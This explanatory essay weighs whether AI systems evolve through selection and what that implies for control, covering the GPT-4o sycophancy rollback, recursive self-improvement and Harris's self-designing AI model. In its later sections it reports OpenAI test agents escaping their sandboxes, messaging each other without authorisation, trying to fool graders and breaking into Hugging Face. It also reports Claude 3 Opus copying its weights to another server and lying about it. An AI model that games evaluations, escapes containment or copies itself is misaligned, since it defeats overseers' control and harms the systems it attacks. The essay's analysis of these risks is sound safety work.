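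Breeders can change a trait they don't select for if it is linked to one they do. Suppose three variants of a model obey an instruction to stop 95%, 90% and 85% of the time, and the least obedient is also the most capable. If developers make one copy of the first, two of the second and three of the third, average obedience falls from 90% to about 88.3%. Nobody wanted less obedience, but the Price equation's selection term for obedience is negative because less obedient variants left more copies. If capability and obedience were unrelated, average obedience would tend to stay the same.

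Developers could also refuse to copy any variant that obeyed less than 90% of the time. One copy of the first variant and two of the second would raise the average obedience rate to about 91.7%, but developers would lose their most capable variant. Competition makes that variant harder to give up. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that this trade-off between usefulness and control adds to the danger.

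Boudry denies that greater ability gives AI systems a desire to escape. Programmers have made chess programs stronger for decades, and the best now far outplay any grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control. In his view, a drive for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs are good evidence that skill doesn't automatically create such a drive. They are weaker evidence about AI agents, because nothing a program learns about chess would help it mislead an engineer or copy itself to another computer. Agents that write code and use the internet have abilities that could help them do both, even if they have no wish to escape. Developers therefore need to measure whether ability and obedience are linked in each new generation of agents.

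### Whether many breeders are still breeders

Another objection is that many people copy and modify open-weight models. In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and his colleagues say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select a model for docility, but a platform may then favour versions that keep users engaged or evade filters, and hostile users may favour versions useful for attacks. These later stages of selection could bring back traits that the original developer removed.

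Boudry replies that selection by many people is still selection by breeders. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced crop varieties and dog breeds without any central plan, and their different aims led to very different animals. Similarly, he argues, AI systems are less likely to all become one selfish type if many people select them for different purposes. Some people may breed harmful AI, but he compares this to tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes, because in both cases the harm comes from what people want.

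Boudry is right about today's open-weight families if the test is who controls reproduction, because people still decide to make each copy. But mistakes are harder to correct when there are many breeders. No single person can end a model's lineage once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, whereas a company with sole control of a model can withdraw it.

Variety among breeders also helps only if they want different things. If most users enjoy flattery, developers with otherwise different aims may all produce flattering models. Boudry and Friederich recall that Darwin distinguished "methodical" selection, in which breeders pursue a goal, from "unconscious" selection, in which their choices change a breed without their intending it. For example, a farmer who keeps the hens that are easiest to catch may end up with slower hens without planning to. AI developers could likewise control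 every copy and still select a trait by accident.

### Containment as a selection pressure

Müller and his colleagues warn that imperfect attempts to contain an evolving system will favour the variants that evade them. Antibiotics, for example, kill susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant survivors with less competition.

Suppose 10,000 copies of an AI system are running without permission, and 10 of them have an inherited way of hiding from a security scan. The scan removes 99% of ordinary copies but only half of those that can hide. After one scan, about 105 copies remain, and 5 of them can hide. Suppose the survivors then multiply back to 10,000 in the same proportions before defenders scan again, and this cycle repeats. The share that can hide rises from 0.1% to about 5% after the first scan, 71% after the second and 99% after the third. A fourth scan would remove only about half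 of all copies.

This effect occurs only if survivors reproduce and pass on what saved them. A copy that escaped only because its computer was off during the scan would have no advantage to pass on. If defenders removed every copy in the first scan, nothing would be left to evolve. Preventing uncontrolled reproduction is therefore much safer than trying to stop it afterwards.

Boudry accepts this and thinks feral AI will probably appear eventually, by accident or on purpose. He also expects it to be very hard to eliminate. In Quillette, he compares it to infectious diseases. After centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox. But he doesn't expect feral AI to destroy humanity. Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and makers of computer viruses and antivirus software have fought for decades without either side winning permanently. He expects defenders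 to use well-behaved AI to hunt down feral AI.

The record of computer viruses offers limited reassurance about AI, because most viruses depend on programmers for useful new features, whereas an AI replicator might change its own methods. Replicators can also do a great deal of harm without overcoming every defense. Antibiotic resistance hasn't ended medicine, but it has made many infections more dangerous. Boudry's examples are stronger evidence against an inevitable catastrophe than against a serious and lasting problem.

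A reader commenting on Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs remain much less hostile to people than wolves are, because they inherit traits that people bred into their ancestors. AI that people had selected for docility might likewise stay somewhat docile after escaping. That would help at first, but selection would gradually remove the docility if it made copies easier to catch.

### Deception and judging by outward behaviour

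In their rejoinder, Müller and his colleagues put particular emphasis on deception. They argue that deceptive AI could gain influence over people, whether the deception evolved or came from training, and could use that influence to acquire more abilities, including the ability to replicate with inherited differences. Ecosystem selection could then replace breeder selection.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that language models only appear to deceive. When a moth's wing pattern fools a predator, the moth survives and leaves more offspring with the same pattern. A language model gains nothing comparable from writing a lie, he says. It learned to write lies from people, just as it learned to write declarations of love without having romantic feelings. He adds that laboratories train against deceptive behaviour, so deceiving reduces a model's chances of having successors.

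Someone who acts on a model's lie is affected in much the same way whether or not the model gains from lying. Boudry grants that even apparent deception can be worrying. His distinction still matters for evolution, because lying will spread by selection only if versions that lie leave more successors. Developers could prevent this by retraining models they catch lying, but successful deception is hard to detect.

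Müller and his colleagues also say that breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare failures easy to miss. For example, if a model fails dangerously in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no failures. If people then gave the model a million tasks a day, it would fail about 100 times a day.

Boudry replies that breeders have always worked this way, choosing dogs for millennia by appearance and behaviour without knowing anything about genes. This answers the claim that outward judgement puts an end to breeding, but not the worry about rare failures. Every copy of a popular model may share the same fault, which could then harm far more people than one bad-tempered dog can.

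A dog doesn't know why a breeder is watching it, but an AI might understand that it is being tested. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish AI with this understanding could hide its motives to pass. They object that this explanation assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. The objection works against the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing. But if training has already produced some harmful behaviour, selection only has to favour the versions whose behaviour the tests miss, so tests that catch only some faults are a form of imperfect containment.

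### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In 2025, OpenAI's training selected for a trait the company did not want. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. It began withdrawing the update three days later. On 2 May, OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

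User approval influenced the update at two stages. During training, it helped to change a single set of weights, which isn't selection between models. Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new version, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. At this second stage OpenAI was choosing between whole versions, so this was a small case of breeder selection. It was also unconscious selection in Darwin's sense, because OpenAI didn't want a flattering model.

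The case supports part of Hendrycks's argument. He predicted in 2023 that models might tell users what they want to hear, and that merely appearing useful could help an AI spread. The case also counts against Boudry's claim that a deployed model's future doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. If people give a thumbs-up to pleasing falsehoods and developers train on those ratings, a model's success at misleading users can affect the next version.

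It also supports the warning about outward behaviour. OpenAI's test results had looked good, but none of its pre-release checks specifically measured flattery. Flattery is easy to notice once millions of people are using a model, but a fault that appeared only in rare or secret circumstances might have lasted much longer.

The withdrawal, on the other hand, fits Boudry and Friederich's account of domestication. OpenAI controlled every copy of the update, so it could return users to an earlier version within days. It also promised to consider such behaviour when deciding on future releases, even if user tests looked good. OpenAI acted like a breeder who notices a mistake and changes the selection criteria. If it had published the weights, it could have stopped recommending the model but could not have recalled the copies.

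Nothing in the episode suggests that GPT-4o was trying to survive. Flattery made the update popular with some users, but it also led OpenAI to withdraw the update. The case shows that breeders can select a harmful trait by accident, but not that AI has escaped their control.

### What both sides would prohibit

Both sides agree that uncontrolled reproduction with inherited differences would be dangerous and that people should prevent it. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Müller and his colleagues accept that catastrophe is less likely while people keep breeder-like control.

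Boudry and Müller's group disagree mainly about how close the danger is. Müller and his colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", a reference to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Boudry objected that the virus's ancestors had evolved in the wild for a very long time, while people have controlled every generation of AI. In their rejoinder, Müller and his colleagues explain that the comparison was about acting on known risks before a disaster. They also cite tests in which AI systems have already copied themselves, including what they call "unauthorized self-copying". That description is too strong for Palisade's experiment, since the researchers had told the agents to replicate. Boudry's comparison also has a weakness, because a language model starts with abilities learned from human writing and wouldn't have to evolve them all in the wild.

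The two sides also differ on how much to give up for safety. Müller and his colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which they take to mean preparing for the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that precautions can also do harm, as when several countries suspended a COVID-19 vaccine over blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots.

This matters little for a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which would hardly affect ordinary users. It matters much more for another of the paper's recommendations. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the reproduction of AI systems should remain under central human control that is "absolute and complete". Taken literally, that would end open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can copy them.

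Regulators would also need a way to tell when a system is moving from one kind of selection to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for five properties:

- The system can create new copies or instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or weights persist and pass to later versions.
- Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning, merging or self-modification.
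- Some versions do better than others, whether on benchmarks, with users or at avoiding removal.
- The system can act on the outside world, for example by renting computers.

An ordinary chatbot with a memory feature has some of these properties but can't copy itself. A coding agent that rewrote its own instructions and could pay for new servers might have all five. Rana and Singh would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. They would also require developers of high-impact agents to record where each version's prompts, memories, tools and modified weights came from.

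Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds but don't say how much variation or persistence would be too much. The records would still let an investigator trace an unwanted trait to the version where it first appeared and check whether versions with the trait left more descendants than versions without it.

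## Which runaway fears depend on evolution

Rana and Singh's five properties describe systems that reproduce and change. An AI system could lack several of them and still get out of its developers' control. People use "runaway" for at least three different fears.

| Fear | What would drive it | Does it need natural selection? | Do weights have to change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies that spread and adapt | Uncontrolled copying with inherited differences | Yes, for the adaptation | No, because prompts and notes can differ too |
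| Research that speeds itself up | AI that makes AI research more productive | No | Usually, because each new model has new weights |
| A system that pursues a goal beyond its limits | A goal, enough ability and weak barriers | No | No |

Only the first fear relies on natural selection, and only in part. Identical copies could do a lot of damage without evolving, although selection would make a varied population harder to remove.

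### Two inferences that fail

Knowing that a person wrote a program doesn't tell us whether anyone can still stop it. People write only part of a current AI system, and even if they had written all of it, it wouldn't follow that the system can't run away. Programmers wrote the Mirai botnet, for example, and it still spread through household devices whose owners had never agreed to run it.

Something can evolve while people still control its copying, which weakens the opposite argument, that AI will run away because it evolves. Maize evolved without escaping the farmers who planted it, and open-weight models probably evolve although people still make every copy. The danger of evolving AI running away arises when people lose control of the copying, which is a separate event.

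Both arguments also leave out the other two fears, that AI research can speed itself up and that an agent will break into a computer to finish a task. Even conclusive proof that AI doesn't evolve would not show whether either fear is justified.

### When research speeds itself up

Suppose AI capability doubles in 12 months, and the better AI then helps researchers so much that each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The second doubling takes 8.4 months and the third about 5.9. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is

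12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months

If each doubling instead takes 1.1 times as long as the one before, progress slows, and ten doublings take about 16 years, compared with less than 3.25 years in the first case. AI contributes to its own improvement in both cases, so a feedback loop isn't enough for a runaway. The gains from the loop also have to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

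Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state this condition in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. Let Ȧ be the rate at which A improves, and C the capability of the models. With the number of researchers and the amount of computing power held constant, progress accelerates by itself if

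ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term measures how past progress affects further progress. In industries from farming to semiconductors it is well below 1, so steady growth has required more and more research. The product measures the feedback loop through AI, in which better algorithms produce more capable models and those models help find better algorithms.

If the elasticities stay constant and the left side adds up to e, each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − e) times as long as the last, so the doubling time is constant when e is 1. A ratio of 0.7 between one doubling time and the previous one corresponds to an e of about 1.5, and a ratio of 1.1 corresponds to an e of about 0.86.

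In practice, the elasticities may fall as something else becomes scarce. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper would cut the total cost by 45%, but making it free would cut the total by only 50%. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls on the part AI can't improve. Shortages of data, computing power or human judgement could have the same effect. But more capable models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and could relieve some of these shortages.

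The acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become very good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the results quickly, without improving as fast at work that is harder to check. Research would then speed up much more than the wider economy.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds the delay between an improvement in AI and the extra research productivity it brings. In the 40-month example, the eighth doubling would take less than a month. That couldn't happen if each doubling depended on a new model that still took months to train.

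None of these conditions requires a population of models. A company could meet them with a single line of models, each with at most one successor, and a large evolving family of models might not meet them.

### How strong the loop was in 2026

Rapid progress doesn't show that the condition holds, because companies have also been adding people and computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and that the supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year, so they try to estimate what the loop would do without this growth.

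They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the return to research at 1. They put the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency at about 6.5. The condition holds if a one-point rise in the index makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, so the loop has about 60% of the strength required to meet the condition, although it seems to be getting stronger.

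The result depends heavily on uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If the other values stay the same, this lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would mean a lower return to research and a higher threshold. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing that goes to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation helps show what to measure, but it can't yet establish whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

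Anthropic published a more direct measure in September 2026, reporting that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind this figure, so the figure needs outside confirmation.

Even if accurate, the 26% figure measures the share of work Claude leads, not how much faster research goes. If Claude did that share instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, but checking its work takes time. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

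Other figures are consistent with this but don't measure the speed of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the amount of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. Anthropic also describes a benchmark on which AI systems try to reproduce the results of published papers, which is easier than deciding what to study. The systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later.

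Surveys are also hard to interpret. Technical workers told METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The corresponding figure in Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview was about 4. People may misjudge how long a task would have taken without help, and neither figure measures how much faster a whole research project goes.

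METR raised this problem when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. According to METR (2026), Anthropic considered the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research to be very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooks the possibility of a large acceleration before research is fully automated.

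The second objection is consistent with the mathematics, because the condition on returns doesn't require full automation. A company could cross the threshold while people still led most of the work, if AI made them productive enough. It could also automate everything and stay below the threshold if new ideas became hard enough to find.

METR's review doesn't cover Claude Mythos Preview or later models. Anthropic published another Risk Report in August, covering events up to 15 July. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust overseeing Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

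### Lineages that design their own successors

Research can accelerate without natural selection, but selection could still affect what kind of AI the research produces. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a future in which AI systems design their own successors and people decide how much computing power each system's successors receive.

The model is a tree of possible programs. Each program designs its successors with certain probabilities, and a successor may have little in common with its parent. A program's fitness is the computing power that people allot to it. People control this fitness but not the designs, so this is a form of breeder selection. Lineages in the model never return to an earlier design, whereas a DNA mutation can reverse an earlier mutation.

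A program's long-run success depends on its whole lineage. Each generation, a lineage grows by a factor equal to the average fitness of its members. Suppose one lineage has an average fitness of 2 in every generation, while another alternates between 3 and 1. The second is ahead by 3 to 2 after one generation, but after ten it has grown 243-fold and the first has grown 1,024-fold. Harris calls the long-run growth factor per generation the lineage exponent, which is 2 for the first lineage and √3, about 1.73, for the second. He proves that a lineage with a permanently higher exponent than all its rivals eventually makes up almost the whole population.

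Average fitness doesn't have to rise. If every program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is worse than its parent, nothing in the model stops the decline because there are no alternatives to select. In the Price equation, the transmission term can outweigh the selection term when each generation can differ greatly from the last.

Harris then proves that average fitness does approach the highest reachable value under two added assumptions. First, the fitness of programs in the tree has an upper limit. Second, each program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself.

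Suppose the limit is 2 and η is one tenth. A locked line with a fitness of 1.9 grows 1.9-fold each generation. Unlocked programs can grow at most 1.8-fold as a group, because at least a tenth of their offspring become locked. The best locked lines therefore take over, even if most new designs fail. Assuming only that each program has a chance η of a successor at least as fit as itself rules out a permanent collapse, but average fitness can still keep rising and falling.

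A program can gain fitness without becoming more useful to people. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of genuine capability and success at deceiving evaluators, and assumes that the two vary and are inherited independently. If capability can contribute up to 10 units of fitness and deception up to 3, the population's fitness approaches 13, with both at their maximum. Honest programs with a fitness of 10 don't take over the population, because equally capable programs that also deceive receive more computing power.

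Harris suggests basing the allotment on objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but selection would no longer specifically favour deceiving people. He also warns that high average fitness offers little protection if a single bad program can cause unlimited harm.

The deception result follows almost directly from the assumption that deception adds to fitness, so it is mainly useful for showing what evaluators must prevent. If detection reduced a program's computing power by more than successful deception increased it, deception would no longer add to fitness on average. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems, programs' reactions to what people or rival programs do, and the merging of code from different lineages. These omissions matter because people already merge open-weight models, and agents communicated extensively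 in the most serious AI incident of 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents in isolated environments, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents escaped these environments, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model library. They also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity.

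The agents were supposed to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. METR's investigators worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and relied partly on AI agents to analyse the large record.

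Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had found the answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly intended to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how agents found their answers, so they gained nothing by continuing.

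Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and refused to join. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI lists adopting other agents' goals as one of four patterns behind the incident, along with cheating, persisting at seemingly impossible tasks and communicating without authorisation.

Natural selection doesn't explain the attack. OpenAI started the agents for its tests, and an agent that helped the group didn't leave more agents like itself. Techniques did spread when agents read one another's messages, which is a little like cultural evolution. But the agents devised and combined these techniques by reasoning about a problem over a few days, so how often they copied each technique explains little of what they achieved.

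The attack didn't require the model's weights to change while it was happening either, because evaluations test a model without training it. But earlier changes to the weights probably contributed. In a training task described in OpenAI's technical report, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which reinforced the behaviour. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly probed off-limits systems and shared data with each other without authorisation.

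The history of the message board also suggests that training mattered. Agents had built an earlier board during training in May, and OpenAI unintentionally erased it while repairing the system in July. Agents using the research model then built another by a different method. They could no longer read the old messages, but they had been trained while the first board existed, and OpenAI thinks this training probably made the idea come to them more easily. As with Cursor's Composer, the model's behaviour influenced its own training, although people ran the training and chose the rewards.

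The incident also raises a difficulty for Harris's advice to replace human judgement with objective tests. The agents had tried to deceive the automated graders, though OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to thwart human reviewers. Even if automated tests remove one reason for systems to deceive people, the systems may still have plenty of reason to cheat on the tests. People would still need to examine how a system got its score, as the researchers did when an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine removed its markers.

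Better safeguards could have made a large difference. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. METR didn't check these findings, but they suggest that the danger depended as much on how OpenAI had set up the tests as on the model.

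### Whether a goal is enough

Instrumental convergence is the usual explanation for why a system without evolved instincts might behave this way. Many different goals share some useful intermediate steps. An agent can rarely finish a task if someone switches it off, and money, computing power and access to other systems help with almost any task. A sufficiently capable agent might therefore try to stay switched on and gain these resources whether its task is to cure a disease or pass a test. It wouldn't need to value survival or power for their own sake.

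Boudry objects that intelligence doesn't bring a drive for power unless programmers or long blind selection put it there, and he uses chess programs as an example. This counts against the claim that any capable system will want power. It doesn't rule out an agent that breaks into a computer only because that is one way to finish its task.

The Hugging Face attack supports a limited version of instrumental convergence. Agents collected passwords and access to other computers because these seemed useful for passing a test, and some began to gather them for the group even when their own tasks didn't benefit. No long history of blind selection had given them a drive for dominance. However, training had rewarded similar behaviour, so the attack doesn't show that a goal and enough ability would have produced the behaviour without that training. The agents that refused to join also show that a difficult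 task doesn't make a system break every rule to complete it.

An agent could copy itself for the same reason that these agents collected passwords. Fortune (2026) describes a case in which Claude 3 Opus, strongly instructed to pursue a goal, copied what it believed were its own weights to another server, then lied about it to researchers posing as its developers. If such a copy were real and could make further copies, a system pursuing a goal could start an uncontrolled population without any prior evolution. The Hugging Face attack didn't reach that stage. Fortune notes that OpenAI could still identify the model responsible and control access to it, which would be much harder if nobody could locate the model or shut it off.
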